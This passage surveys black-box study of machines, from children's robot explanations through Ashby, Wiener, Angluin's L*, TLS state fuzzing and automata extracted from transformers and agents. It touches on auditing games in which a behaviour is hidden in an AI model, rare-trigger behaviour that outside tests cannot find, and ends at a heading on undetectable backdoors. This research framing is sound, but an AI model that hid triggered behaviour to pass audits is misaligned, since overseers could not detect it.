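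Their account complicates Braitenberg's claim about complexity. Naomi describes the robot as having one wish, while it actually has two rules, so she underestimated its complexity if we count rules. But a machine that can want something and recognize it needs far more inside than one light sensor and two rules. Whether people overestimate a mechanism's complexity may depend on whether we count the rules in their explanation or the machinery those rules would require.

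After each free explanation, the adult asked about things the child had not mentioned, such as what the robot did on the rug. Of the 21 explanations the children gave without help, 7 were purely technological and 6 purely psychological. Of the 22 they gave with help, 19 were purely technological and none was purely psychological. Levy and Mioduser take this as a sign that the adult's support helped the children reach more complex technological rules. However, the adult knew the program and could ask about exactly the conditions that mattered. A question about what the robot does on the rug already contains a rule's condition, so the child needs only to add the action.

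A sample of six children is too small to show how common any of these patterns is. Levy and Mioduser also caution that all the children did the tasks in the same order, so the effect of harder tasks cannot be cleanly separated from that of practice. The study also had no comparison group that watched the robots without programming any.

In *Theoretical vocabularies and styles of explanation of robot behaviours in children*, Datteri and Zecca (2017) worked with a class teacher in Milan to show first-year primary pupils two small wheeled robots that adults, rather than the children, had programmed. The robots turned away from near obstacles and towards distant ones, made a series of odd movements when something was close in front, and ran at half speed for a while after meeting a certain number of obstacles, as if they were tired. Over three weekly 90-minute sessions, four groups of children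 watched the robots for about ten minutes at a time and then discussed what the robots were doing and why.

Datteri and Zecca object that Levy and Mioduser's categories run together the words a child uses and the kind of explanation the child gives. A child may mention a mental state as a cause ("because it was thinking"), or mention a purpose without attributing a mind to the robot ("to find" something). They therefore sort explanations in two ways at once. The examples come from the children in Milan, slightly shortened:

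| | With words for mental states | Without words for mental states |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a cause | It stopped because it was thinking about where to go | It has two USB keys inside |
| Gives a purpose | It wants to visit its friend | It is digging to find things |

This is an improvement, since engineers also explain machines by their purposes. People can say that a thermostat switches the heating on to keep a room warm without believing that it has wishes. The boundary is still blurred in places. Datteri and Zecca admit that wanting to visit a friend could be the cause of the movement as well as its purpose, and they class it as a purpose only tentatively.

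Their article illustrates each kind of explanation but does not report how often each occurred, so it cannot show which kind children prefer. A single student coded the transcripts. The size of the class is also uncertain, because the article gives it as 23 but lists 16 boys and 6 girls. The teachers and researchers did not much care whether the children found the right program, since they wanted to teach observation and experiment. The study therefore cannot show how hard it is to work out a program from what a machine does, even though the adults knew the correct answer.

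An earlier exercise in Milan shows in more detail how an investigation can go wrong. *Learning to explain* (Datteri, Zecca and colleagues, 2013) describes 18 second-year pupils studying a Lego robot that backed or steered away from anything closer than 20 centimetres. A light on top was normally green and turned red during these manoeuvres. At first many of the children thought the supervisor was secretly steering the robot by remote control. Then one child suggested that green meant everything was fine and red meant the robot was about to hit something. This was close to the truth, but the children changed their minds when the supervisor asked whether everybody agreed. The robot sometimes steered when nothing was near and sometimes drove on when something was, perhaps because light or the uneven wooden walls disturbed its sensors. The next suggestion was that the colour went with the robot's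 speed.

Eventually the supervisor lifted the robot off the floor, put his hands near its sensors and told the children to watch the wheels. This was an excellent experiment that removed most of the disturbances, but the supervisor had written the program, so he already knew how it worked when he thought of the experiment.

### How knowing the answer affects the investigation

For Datteri and colleagues, one advantage of robots over plants or insects is that the teacher can know the mechanism, and so can judge the children's explanations and guide them. Datteri and Zecca give the example of a class that thinks a robot seeks light and proposes three experiments with a lamp in different positions. A teacher who knows that the robot doesn't react to light can see that it will do nearly the same thing in all three. Someone teaching or repairing has no reason to give up this advantage. But it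 becomes a problem when the purpose is to find out what a method can discover, because a result credited to the method may have depended on what the builder already knew.

Ashby answered with a strict rule that the experimenter may use no "borrowed" knowledge. He imagined a box that had just fallen from a flying saucer, so that nobody knew anything about its contents. Everything the experimenter can learn from such a box, he argued, comes from rearranging the protocol, the record of inputs and outputs: "all that, and nothing more". If the record contradicts anyone's expectation, however confident, the experimenter must go by the record.

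Under this rule, the builder of vehicle 2b may report that the wheels ran at 9 and 13 when the sensors read 0.8 and 0.4. Although he soldered the wires crossed, he may report this only if he can produce a record from which someone without the plan would draw the same conclusion.

Ashby's rule restricts what one may conclude from a record, but not how one chooses the inputs. In one version of Braitenberg's fourth vehicle, more light speeds up the motor to a certain point and then slows it down. Suppose the wires are crossed and the motor starts to slow above a reading of 0.9. Someone who tries readings of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 will take the machine for an ordinary vehicle 2b, but the builder will know to try 0.95 straight away. His record satisfies Ashby's rule, and any stranger could draw the right conclusion from it, though a stranger might never have produced it.

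A builder can also interpret the data to fit what they expect of the machine. When the Lego robot steered away though nothing was there, the children took this as evidence against their theory, but someone who knew the program could attribute it to a disturbed sensor. The sensor explanation was probably right in that case. But a builder who has made a wiring mistake will be tempted to explain away odd observations in the same way, and those observations would have revealed the mistake.

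*Darkening the Black Box* (2017) raises a more radical doubt about relying on the record alone. According to the paper, the observer and the box together produce the pattern that the observer finds, so one can ask only whether a description is viable, not whether it is true. Ashby accepted part of this. He treated the experimenter and the box as a single system in which each acts on the other, and said that somebody must first choose which inputs to use and which outputs to observe. But the paper assumes that nobody can open the box. One can open Braitenberg's vehicles, and anyone who concludes that crossed wires are straight is wrong, however useful the conclusion has been.

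### Ways of keeping the answer out

The most direct remedy is to give the machine to a second investigator who has not seen the plan. In auditing games, for example, one team hides a behaviour in an AI model and another tries to find it. The builder may still give the answer away unintentionally. A horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. In 1907 the German psychologist Oskar Pfungst explained that the horse stopped tapping when it saw tiny movements its questioners made unconsciously, and that it failed when they did not know the answer. An adult who asks a child whether the robot always turns may be giving a similar hint, so the person who talks to the investigator should not know the plan either.

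Even then, the second investigator always has some prior knowledge. Someone who has read Braitenberg will soon suspect crossed wires, and mechatronics students know a lot about sensors and motors before they examine their alien creature. Anyone taking part in such a test also knows that there is something to find.

Choosing the inputs at random prevents the builder from picking the revealing ones. Ashby thought that for a completely unknown box, throwing a die was as defensible as any other method, since there were no facts yet to justify a better one. But someone still has to decide which inputs the die selects from. If the lamp is too weak to produce a reading above 0.8, no number of throws will reveal the fourth vehicle's peculiarity.

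Random tests can also miss things that lie within their range. Twenty random readings between 0 and 1 have about a 12 per cent chance of never landing above 0.9. If a box has ten switches and does something unusual for only one of their 1,024 combinations, 1,000 random settings will miss it about 38 per cent of the time. Ashby recognised that an experimenter who knows similar boxes may explore a new one more efficiently. Choosing inputs at random loses that efficiency in order to keep the builder's knowledge out of the tests.

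A third possibility is to let a fixed procedure draw the conclusions, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the plan. But the builder's knowledge can still enter when somebody writes the procedure. In *Learning the Ashby Box*, Cretu (2019) constructed an automatic observer and controller for machines like a small device of Ashby's that cyberneticians treat as the prototype of a black box. He started from assumptions implicit in the device's design. This is a reasonable way to build a controller, but its success doesn't show how an observer without those assumptions would do. Similarly, a program that assumes wheel speeds rise linearly with light will describe vehicle 2b correctly after three tests. Given only readings below 0.9 from the fourth vehicle, it will fit them just as well but be wrong about any brighter light.

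Investigators can also write down their predictions before they run the machine, so that they cannot reinterpret a failure afterwards. Someone who believes that vehicle 2a is afraid of light should predict that it will turn away from a lamp straight ahead, and the collision will prove him wrong. The value of this exercise depends on who chooses the test, however. With a lamp off to one side, the theory of fear and the wiring diagram lead to the same prediction, so a success would not favour either. A builder could also get a perfect score without learning anything from the behaviour, by taking his predictions from the plan instead of the record.

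These precautions work better together. The builder could lock the plan away, a third person could set the range of inputs, and a computer could draw from that range. An investigator who has seen only the resulting record would then commit to predictions for new inputs, and somebody else would mark them. The builder still chooses the machine, however, and even an honest builder may pick one that suits the method. The three tests that reveal the wiring of vehicle 2b also work on 2a and on the versions of the third vehicle with one pair of sensors, but they fail on the fourth. A demonstration on the second and third vehicles alone would make the method look more reliable than it is.

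## How is a machine's function recovered from inputs and outputs alone?

Without the builder's plan, an experimenter has to work out a description of the machine from a record of its inputs and outputs. Ashby thought this took no special insight. In his account, the experimenter sits in front of levers and dials, writes down what they show at each step, and then sorts the record. Norbert Wiener worked out a procedure for machines whose output varies continuously, and the computer scientist Dana Angluin found one for machines whose outputs show only part of their state.

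### Sorting a protocol into a table

Ashby's example is a box with two inputs, α and β, and four outputs, f, g, h and j. He gives a protocol of 17 steps:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | α | α | α | α | α | β | β | β | α |
| Output | g | j | f | f | f | f | h | h | h |

| Step | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
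| Input | α | β | α | β | β | α | β | α |
| Output | j | f | h | j | f | h | j | f |

At step 1 the input was α and the output g, and at step 2 the output was j. So under α, g went to j. The 17 steps contain 16 such transitions. Ashby sorts them by the input and output at the time, and lists what came next:

| Input | After f | After g | After h | After j |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | f, f, f | j | j, j, j | f, f |
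| β | h, h, h | (never observed) | h, h | f, f |

The letters within each cell agree, so the present input and output determine the next output. Ashby calls such a table single-valued. He can keep one letter per cell and use the table to predict the outputs for input sequences he has never tried. Starting from f, for example, the inputs β, α, α, α should produce h, j, f and f.

The finished table looks better supported than it is. Three observations support the entry for h under α, but only one supports the entry for g under α, so we can't tell whether that transition is repeatable. The cell for g under β is empty because the box showed g only at step 1, and none of the observed transitions leads back to it. Ashby calls a state inaccessible if no sequence of inputs can bring it back. One of his examples is an enemy mine that explodes while somebody is investigating it. A psychologist who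 studies how animals learn has the same problem, but can start again with another animal.

The builder of the box has two more ways to fill the empty cell. If the box shows g whenever he switches it on, he can restart it and apply β, which adds a line to the protocol. He could also look the answer up in the plan, but then the table would contain an entry that the protocol does not support. Two pages after the table with the empty cell, Ashby prints it again with f filled in and no explanation. Nothing in the 17 steps favours f over g, h or j. Ashby may have known the answer because he had invented the box.

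Sometimes a cell contains different letters. Another of Ashby's protocols, for a box with a single input, runs D, G, A, H, C, L, H, C, L, H, C, F, C. Here C leads to L twice and then to F. The experimenter can look for something he has left out, like a chemist who finds that a system becomes predictable once he accounts for traces of chloride. Or he can settle for probabilities and say that C leads to L about two times in three. If the probabilities hold steady over a long record and depend only on the present state, the box is a Markov chain.

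### Matching a box with noise

A table works only when the inputs and outputs can be listed separately, but the voltage in an amplifier can take any value within a range, and the output may also depend on the input a moment earlier. For such devices, Wiener proposed comparing the black box with a set of white boxes, each computing a known function of the input. The investigator feeds the same random noise into the black box and a white box, multiplies their outputs at each moment, and averages the product over time. The average measures how much of the white box's function the black box contains.

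The white boxes must be chosen so that the product of any two boxes' outputs averages zero. This keeps one box's share from getting mixed up with another's. Wiener also scaled each box so that the square of its output averages one.

Suppose the black box computes y = 3x + 2(x² − 1), which the investigator does not know. Each x is an independent draw from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. For this distribution x and x³ average 0, x² averages 1 and x⁴ averages 3. One white box outputs x and another outputs x² − 1. With E for the average:

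- E[y · x] = 3·E[x²] + 2·E[x³ − x] = 3·1 + 2·0 = 3
- E[y · (x² − 1)] = 3·E[x³ − x] + 2·E[x⁴ − 2x² + 1] = 3·0 + 2·(3 − 2 + 1) = 4

The coefficient of x is therefore 3. This example skips Wiener's scaling, and the square of x² − 1 averages 2, so the investigator has to divide the 4 by 2 to get the correct coefficient, 2. A further white box that outputs x³ − 3x gets a coefficient of zero. The investigator can also check that no terms are missing, because the square of y averages 17, of which 3x accounts for 9 and 2(x² − 1) for the other 8.

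A real investigator has a finite recording instead of exact averages. With 100 independent readings, the estimate of the first coefficient would typically be off by about 0.8, and with 10,000 by about 0.08.

The noise matters because simpler inputs can mislead. Someone who tested this box only with 1 and −1 would get 3 and −3 and take it for a plain amplifier, since x² − 1 is zero at both. Wiener called electrical noise "in a sense a universal input", because sooner or later it comes close to any given curve. Engineers had been used to analysing circuits with pure tones, which works only when a circuit's response to two signals together equals the sum of its responses to each. Wiener compared attempts to extend this method to other circuits with the last stages of Ptolemaic astronomy, when astronomers kept adding epicycles.

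Like other random tests, noise can still miss rare behaviour. If an amplifier behaves differently for inputs above 5 or below −5, a standard normal signal will reach those values only about once in 1.7 million readings.

For a box with a memory, Wiener summarised the input's past as a list of numbers and used white boxes that compute polynomials in those numbers. The number of white boxes needed grows quickly with the length of the list and the degree of the polynomials. A list of ten numbers, with polynomials up to the third degree, requires 286 white boxes.

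Wiener also described circuits that would set the coefficients automatically, so that a bank of white boxes would become a working equivalent of the black box. He compared this to a gene that serves as a template for another gene. But he noted that the copy's internal structure might be "vastly different" from the original's. In the example above, the black box might add 2 to its input, separately double the input and subtract 1, and then multiply the two results. The product (x + 2)(2x − 1) equals 3x + 2(x² − 1) for every x, yet nothing inside that box computes 3x or x² − 1.

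### When the output hides the state

Ashby's table works because the dials show the whole state of his box. Suppose instead that a box has two buttons, *a* and *b*, one lamp, and a wheel inside with three positions. Button *a* moves the wheel on by one position, and *b* does nothing. The lamp is on only in the starting position, so a table sorted by whether the lamp is on has conflicting entries for pressing *a* when it is dark. Sometimes the lamp stays dark, and sometimes it comes on.

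This box is a finite-state machine, which means it has a limited number of internal states and its next state depends on its present state and input. It is a Moore machine, so its output depends only on its present state. In a Mealy machine, the output also depends on the latest input.

In *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples*, Angluin (1987) showed that an investigator who may ask the right questions can recover such a machine exactly. Her algorithm, L*, identifies hidden states by what can happen next. *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) traces this idea to the Myhill–Nerode theorem. For the lamp box, the theorem means that two sequences of presses lead to the same state exactly when no further presses could make the lamp behave differently after one sequence than after the other.

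The investigator asks two kinds of question. In a membership query, the investigator asks for the output after a given input sequence, starting from a reset, such as whether the lamp is on after *a*, *a*, *b*. In an equivalence query, the investigator proposes a complete machine and asks whether it is right. If it is wrong, the answer includes a counterexample, a sequence for which the two machines give different outputs.

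The answers to membership queries go into an observation table. Each row stands for a sequence of presses, and each column for further presses that follow it. Some rows are main rows, which stand for the states found so far, and the table also has a row for every sequence that is one press longer than a main row. Before the investigator can read a machine off the table, it must meet two conditions, which Adriaensen and Maene (2024) define in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*:

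- The table is *closed* if every row that is one press longer than a main row matches some main row. If one doesn't, that press has led to a state that is not yet on the list.
- The table is *consistent* if any two main rows that match still match after the same extra press. If they don't, the investigator has mistaken two states for one.

For the lamp box, the procedure goes like this:

1. The only main row is the empty sequence, and the only column shows the lamp with no further presses. The lamp is on at the start, off after *a* and on after *b*. The row for *a* matches no main row, so the table is not closed, and the investigator makes *a* a main row.
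2. The lamp is off after both *aa* and *ab*. The table is now closed and consistent, and it describes a machine with two states, in which the first *a* turns the lamp off for good.
3. The investigator proposes this machine in an equivalence query and gets back the counterexample *aaa*, after which the real lamp is on. He makes *aaa* and its beginnings, *a* and *aa*, main rows and fills in the rows that are one press longer.
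4. The rows for *a* and *aa* match, because the lamp is off after both. But one more *a* leaves it off in the first case and turns it on in the second. The table is therefore inconsistent, and the investigator adds a column for one further *a*.

The table now looks like this:

| Sequence | Lamp | Lamp after one more *a* |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | on | off |
| *a* | off | off |
| *aa* | off | on |
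| *aaa* | on | off |
| *b* | on | off |
| *ab* | off | off |
| *aab* | off | on |
| *aaaa* | off | off |
| *aaab* | on | off |

Only three patterns occur, and each corresponds to a position of the wheel: on–off, off–off and off–on. Pressing *a* leads from each to the next and from the last back to the first, while *b* changes nothing. A second equivalence query confirms this machine. The investigator has identified it without opening the box, using the lamp's state after 14 different sequences.

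The procedure always ends. Every counterexample adds at least one new state to the table, so learning a machine with n states takes at most n equivalence queries. If there are k possible inputs and the longest counterexample has length m, the table has at most (k + 1)(n + m(n − 1)) rows and n columns. Multiplying the two gives the maximum number of membership queries, which grows roughly as kmn². For the lamp box, the maximum is 3 × 9 × 3 = 81.

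Later algorithms need fewer queries. *Formalized Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning* (2026) gives a bound for one of them, L#, that is proportional to kn² + n log m. For 100 states (n), 10 inputs (k) and counterexamples 1,000 steps long (m), the formula for L* gives a limit of about 109 million queries, while the formula for L# gives about 101,000, apart from a constant factor.

Much of this efficiency comes from choosing the questions. If the investigator has only a fixed set of sequences and answers, finding the smallest machine that fits them is NP-hard in general, as Adriaensen and Maene note. No known method for an NP-hard problem is fast in every case.

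### Who answers the equivalence queries?

Testing a sealed box can answer membership queries, but it can't establish whether a diagram of the box is correct. *Model learning*, a survey article, explains that Angluin's approach assumes a "minimally adequate teacher" who can answer both kinds of question. A builder with the plan could be this teacher, but every counterexample would then give the investigator some knowledge of the box's construction. The sequence *aaa*, for instance, led the investigator directly to his mistake.

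In a black-box study, tests have to replace the teacher. The simplest tests are random. A test of five random button presses has a 31 per cent chance of contradicting the two-state guess about the lamp box, and ten such tests have only about a 2 per cent chance of all missing the mistake. The W-method is more systematic. It produces a set of tests that is certain to expose any mistake, as long as the real machine has no more than a stated number of states. Raising that limit by one state multiplies the number of tests by roughly the number of inputs, but no finite set of tests can guarantee to expose every mistake without such a limit.

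### Faults in security software

Computer scientists call this kind of work model learning, and it has found faults in programs whose developers had the source code. Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the standard protocol that browsers and websites use to set up encrypted connections. "Protocol" here means a set of rules for exchanging messages, rather than a record, as in Ashby's usage. De Ruiter and Poll (2015), in *Protocol State Fuzzing of TLS Implementations*, treated nine TLS implementations as black boxes.

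A TLS connection begins with a handshake. The client sends a hello message, and the server replies with a certificate. The client then sends material for a shared key, a notice that it is switching to encryption, and a checksum of the handshake so far. After the server has sent its own notice and checksum, the two sides can exchange data. De Ruiter and Poll used a program based on L* to send servers eight kinds of message in many different orders. They wrote an adapter that turned each abstract message into a real one and kept track of the keys. Writing it didn't require the servers' code, but it did require a good deal of knowledge about TLS. Ashby's experimenter would have had no comparable knowledge about a box from a flying saucer.

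They used the W-method for the equivalence queries and allowed for two more states than the program had found. Because a closed connection stays closed, they also had the program skip sequences that continued after the connection had closed. On one server, this reduced the number of tests from 68,578 to 4,126 and the time from just over four hours to 27 minutes.

The learned machines had between 6 and 16 states, and learning one took from 6 minutes to more than 8 hours. Forming the guesses took at most 1,370 membership queries per server. Checking them took between 517 and 26,353 tests, which replaced equivalence queries, and every server needed more tests than membership queries.

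De Ruiter and Poll found new security flaws in three of the nine programs. The machine for one version of GnuTLS had 12 states, some of which formed a shadow copy of the handshake. The server entered this copy when the client sent a heartbeat request, which keeps a connection alive, before the handshake was over. The handshake then seemed normal until the server rejected the client's last message. The learned machine showed when this happened, but the cause was in the code. The server stored the handshake messages to compute their checksum, and a heartbeat request emptied the store. An attacker who emptied it on both sides at once could have tampered with the handshake unnoticed, although the timing would have been difficult. The developers fixed the bug, and the machine for a later version had seven states.

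The flaw in Java's TLS library was worse. Its state machine had a second path to data exchange in which the client never announced the switch to encryption. The server encrypted its own messages but accepted unencrypted ones from the client. Oracle released a fix in January 2015. The machine had nine states before and after the fix, so counting states would not have revealed the problem. Beurdouche and colleagues found the same flaw independently by testing programs against a reference machine they had built by hand. De Ruiter and Poll think their own method has wider coverage because it does not start from such a reference.

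In OpenSSL, the third program, an extra switch message after the handshake caused the server to use the same keys in both directions. OpenSSL also couldn't be fully described by a finite-state machine, because it saved heartbeat requests that arrived during the handshake and answered them all afterwards. Predicting the replies would require a separate state for every possible number of saved requests, so De Ruiter and Poll had to leave heartbeats out. Another program, miTLS, sometimes replied so late that the same message seemed to get different answers. This was the problem of disagreeing letters in Ashby's table, and they solved it by waiting longer for replies.

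De Ruiter and Poll say that the method would miss a back door that opens only after somebody sends the same message 100 times, and mistakes in how a program reads the contents of a message. It would not have found Heartbleed, a notorious bug in OpenSSL. Somebody also has to decide which behaviour is wrong, because the TLS standard is written in English prose that leaves programmers some freedom. All nine programs had different machines. Janssen (2021), in *Fingerprinting TLS Implementations Using Model Learning*, used such differences to identify a server's software, learning the machines of more than 200 versions of two TLS programs as fingerprints. Maehren, Erinola and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Internet-Based State Learning of TLS State Machines*, report that researchers have repeatedly used the approach to find bugs and vulnerabilities in open-source programs.

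### Machines learned from neural networks

A trained network has no source code to check for the reason behind an odd state, so a small machine that describes its behaviour would be even more useful. Adriaensen and Maene trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to track the state of simple machines with known diagrams. They then used a version of L* to extract a machine from each network. Their equivalence check uses the network's activations, so the method is partly white-box. For five of the seven tasks, they recovered the exact machine from all three networks trained for that task, each time in 0.3 seconds or less.

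A method can recover the intended machine without describing the network exactly. On one of these five tasks, the networks got only 95 per cent of the last ten positions right in sequences of 100 symbols. The extracted machine makes none of these mistakes, so it also agreed with the networks only 95 per cent of the time. If a network has not learned a small machine, there may be none to extract. On another task, tracking whether the number of ones so far is odd or even, the networks got only about the first 17 symbols right on average. Near the end of long sequences, the extracted machines agreed with them about half the time, which is no better than chance.

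Da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, use only a network's yes-or-no answers. They study languages with nesting, such as balanced brackets, where every opening bracket has a matching closing one. A finite-state machine cannot handle unlimited nesting, because it would need another state for each additional open bracket. Da Silva and Yovine therefore learn tree automata, which read a nested sequence as a branching tree. They replace equivalence queries with checks on random trees, using more than a thousand trees per check under their stricter settings. Those settings give the procedure at most a 0.5 per cent chance of accepting a machine that is wrong about more than 0.5 per cent of trees drawn this way.

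They first tried the method on 15 known grammars. Each took between 1,062 and 4,873 queries and produced a machine with one to four states. They then tested a transformer that another researcher had trained to recognise balanced brackets, loosening the settings because each query took longer. An established version of the algorithm, adapted to use only inputs and outputs, needed just 136 queries to produce exactly the textbook grammar for balanced brackets.

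The algorithm reached this seemingly perfect result without using the network's answers about unbalanced sequences. It assumed that each answer was no. When da Silva and Yovine checked, the network accepted 33 of the 78 unbalanced sequences that had come up. They then let the algorithm learn from these answers too. It made 13,594 queries, of which 12,001 were unbalanced sequences, and the network accepted 9,535 of those. This is not an overall error rate, because the algorithm chooses its queries based on earlier answers. But the established version would have produced the textbook grammar even from a network that accepted every sequence. The procedure assumed that the network had learned its task, and this hid the network's failure to do so.

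Language models pose a further obstacle because they have so many possible inputs. If each of 50,000 word pieces counts as a separate input, the formula for L# gives about 5 million queries for a machine with only ten states. One remedy is to treat many inputs as one. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) does this with numbers, for example by treating all those from 0 to 10 alike. Its method takes a few seconds to infer a machine from the execution traces of a network that reads its input one item at a time. The networks in these experiments were at least 99.89 per cent accurate at their tasks, so they had learned something that a small machine could describe.

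Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, apply a similar idea to agents, language models that carry out tasks in many steps. They recorded 20 runs of an agent on each of 12 security-testing tasks and had a language model sort the agent's actions and their results into a few categories. A standard algorithm then merged points in the runs that had similar continuations. The result is a Markov chain, the kind of statistical description Ashby suggested for boxes that do not always respond in the same way. In one task, once the agent had found what it needed, it finished immediately in 30 per cent of cases and otherwise went on exploring. If that figure rests on 20 occasions, the true rate could plausibly be from 12 to 54 per cent. The chain also depends on the categories, since a poor grouping can make a predictable process look random.

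*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) builds machines in which an arrow means that one step came directly after another in some recorded run. This is close to Ashby's sorting of transitions, and a computer does it in milliseconds. The machines help to predict an agent's next step and whether a run will fail. When used as a memory of how to carry out tasks, they also beat an existing method on all eight datasets. But they come only from recorded runs, so a missing arrow may mean that the agent never makes that transition, or only that it had no reason to in those runs. As with the empty cell in Ashby's table, somebody would have to run the agent again to find out.

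## What can study from the outside never settle?

Another run can fill an empty cell in a table or test a missing arrow, but some gaps remain however many runs the experimenter makes, even when the box behaves with perfect regularity. Ashby found one such gap in circuits of relays, which are switches operated by an electromagnet.

### Many wirings, one behaviour

Ashby cites the American engineer Claude Shannon for the result that indefinitely many networks can produce any given behaviour. Suppose a circuit has to conduct when, and only when, relays X and Y are both on. One design puts a contact of X and a contact of Y in series, so that the current must pass through both. Another puts a contact of X before two parallel routes, one that conducts when Y is on and one that conducts when X is off. The second route never carries current, because the first contact blocks it whenever X is off,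 so the two circuits conduct under exactly the same conditions.

The difference matters when something breaks. If the contact in the useless route sticks shut, the more elaborate circuit conducts whenever X is on, whether Y is on or off. The simple circuit has no such contact. Someone who knows only which settings make the circuit conduct can predict how either design behaves while it works, but not how it will behave after a fault.

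Even a complete table of states leaves open what the states are. Ashby compares two machines, M and N, whose tables give the next state for each present state and input:

| M | from a | from b | from c | from d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| input α | a | c | d | c |
| input β | b | a | d | c |

| N | from g | from h | from j | from k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| input δ | k | j | h | g |
| input ε | k | h | g | g |

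M's table turns into N's if one renames a, b, c and d as h, j, g and k, and the inputs α and β as ε and δ, though the two tables look unrelated. Ashby calls such machines isomorphic, and concludes that a table identifies a mechanism only "up to an isomorphism".

Isomorphic machines can be made of quite different things. One of Ashby's examples compares a mechanical device with an electrical one. In the first, an axle turns a heavy wheel through a spring while a trough of liquid drags on the wheel. In the second, a voltage drives a current through a coil, a resistor and a capacitor. Both obey the equation a·z″ + b·z′ + c·z = w, where w is the input, z the output, z′ the rate at which z changes and z″ the rate at which z′ changes. For the wheel, a is its inertia, b the friction and c the stiffness of the spring. If the circuit has the same values of a, b and c, the two devices turn any sequence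 of inputs into the same sequence of readings. When a cover hides everything between the input and output dials, no test on the dials can tell the devices apart.

Ashby's limit applies to a given set of inputs and outputs. He points out that a radio has one diagram of connections for electrical tests and another for mechanical ones, because an insulator joins two parts firmly but carries no current. Adding an instrument can rule out some mechanisms, as a magnet held near the cover probably would, but several usually remain.

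When the outputs hide part of the state, the number of states is uncertain too. *Deterministic Automata* (Calude, Calude and Khoussainov, 1996) compares a one-state machine that always outputs 0 with a two-state machine that outputs 0 in either state and never changes state. No experiment can distinguish them. The paper also proves that the smallest machine with a given behaviour is unique apart from the names of its states. The three-state machine that L* recovered from the lamp box is the smallest with the box's behaviour, but the real wheel could have six positions, with the lamp on in every third.

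A builder with the wiring diagram can settle all this at once, if the box matches the diagram. A wiring mistake that doesn't change the box's behaviour will pass every outside test, and only someone who opens the box will notice it. The makers of a trained network can also see every connection, but more than one explanation may still fit.

### Tests that destroy the evidence

In 1956 the American mathematician Edward Moore showed that an experimenter can know a machine's table completely and still be unable to find out which state it started in. His example has four states and two inputs, 0 and 1. Its output is also 0 or 1, shown here as a lamp that is off or on:

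| Present state | Lamp | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| q1 | off | q4 | q3 |
| q2 | off | q1 | q3 |
| q3 | off | q4 | q4 |
| q4 | on | q2 | q2 |

If the lamp is on at the start, the machine is in q4. If it is off, the experimenter has to choose an input. Input 0 turns the lamp on if the machine started in q1 or q3, but not if it started in q2. Input 1 turns the lamp on if the machine started in q3, but not if it started in q1 or q2. So for any two states, some experiment gives different results.

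Each input also changes the machine's state. After input 0, a machine that started in q1 and one that started in q3 are both in q4, so they behave identically from then on. After input 1, machines that started in q1 and q2 are both in q3. The experimenter needs both inputs to identify q1, but whichever he tries first removes the difference that the other would have revealed. He can identify q2 if he tries input 0 first, or q3 if he tries input 1 first, but he can never prove that the machine started in q1. He always knows the machine's current state after a single input, even when he can't determine which state it started in.

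As Calude and colleagues note, researchers have taken this as a discrete model of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which limits how precisely a particle can have both a position and a momentum. The likeness is limited, because a second copy of Moore's machine in the same state removes the uncertainty. The experimenter applies 0 to the first copy and 1 to the second. For q1, the first copy's lamp is then on and the second's is off. Both lamps are off for q2 and on for q3. A reset button that restores the unknown starting state would work equally well.

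Moore's experimenter already has the machine's whole plan, so knowing how it was built helps only if that includes knowing the starting state. Opening the machine helps only before the first input, because afterwards it is in q4 whether it started in q1 or q3, and nothing inside records which. People who investigate a machine after an accident may be in the same position. A builder can prevent this by fitting a log, so that different histories no longer end in the same state.

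### Combination locks

Even when a machine always starts in the same state, testing it from outside can miss behavior that only a rare input triggers. Suppose a lock has n positions, each taking one of k symbols, and gives no sign of progress until it opens. Finding the combination may take kⁿ trials, which for ten digits means 10,000 with four positions and a million with six. No strategy improves on this, because each failure rules out only one combination. Yet a lock that opens after six correct digits in a row needs only seven states, and until someone opens it, it behaves exactly like a one-state box that never opens.

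*New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager and Melse, 2024) traces the example to Moore and explains why any finite set of tests, including one produced by the W-method, needs an assumption such as a limit on the number of states. If the longest test has N inputs, a faulty machine may follow the specification for N inputs and depart from it at the next one.

M. P. Vasilevskii and T. S. Chow independently devised the W-method in the 1970s. As Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, describe it, each test joins three pieces:

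- a sequence that brings the specified machine to one of its states
- up to k + 1 arbitrary inputs, where k is the number of extra states the tester allows for
- a sequence that helps to tell the states apart.

In the lamp box, the tester can reach the three states by pressing nothing, *a* or *aa*, and can tell them apart by comparing the results of pressing nothing more and of pressing *a*. The recipe gives 11 different tests if the tester allows for no extra states, 12,287 for ten extra states, and about 12.6 million for twenty.

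Vaandrager and Melse object that someone who cannot see inside a box has no sensible way to justify a small limit. Five more yes-or-no variables could give the lamp box 96 states instead of 3, and allowing for the 93 extra states would take about 10²⁹ tests. The American engineer Frederick Hennie complained in 1964 that such tests were impractical if the number of states might grow appreciably.

They propose assuming that every state of the real machine can be reached by a sequence from a chosen list followed by at most k more inputs. This allows for far more states at the same k. They prove that several established kinds of test, including the W-method, already cover machines that meet this assumption, so testers learn more from the same tests. But the number of tests still grows exponentially with k, and the tests still miss a lock with a long enough combination.

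The builder of a lock can look up its combination, but a builder's knowledge is a less reliable source for the limit on the number of states, because extra states often come from mistakes. Nobody planned the shadow copy of the handshake in GnuTLS, for example, so a limit based on its developers' intentions would have left out the states in that copy. Testers would then be assuming that the program matched its plan, which is what they had set out to check.

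### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

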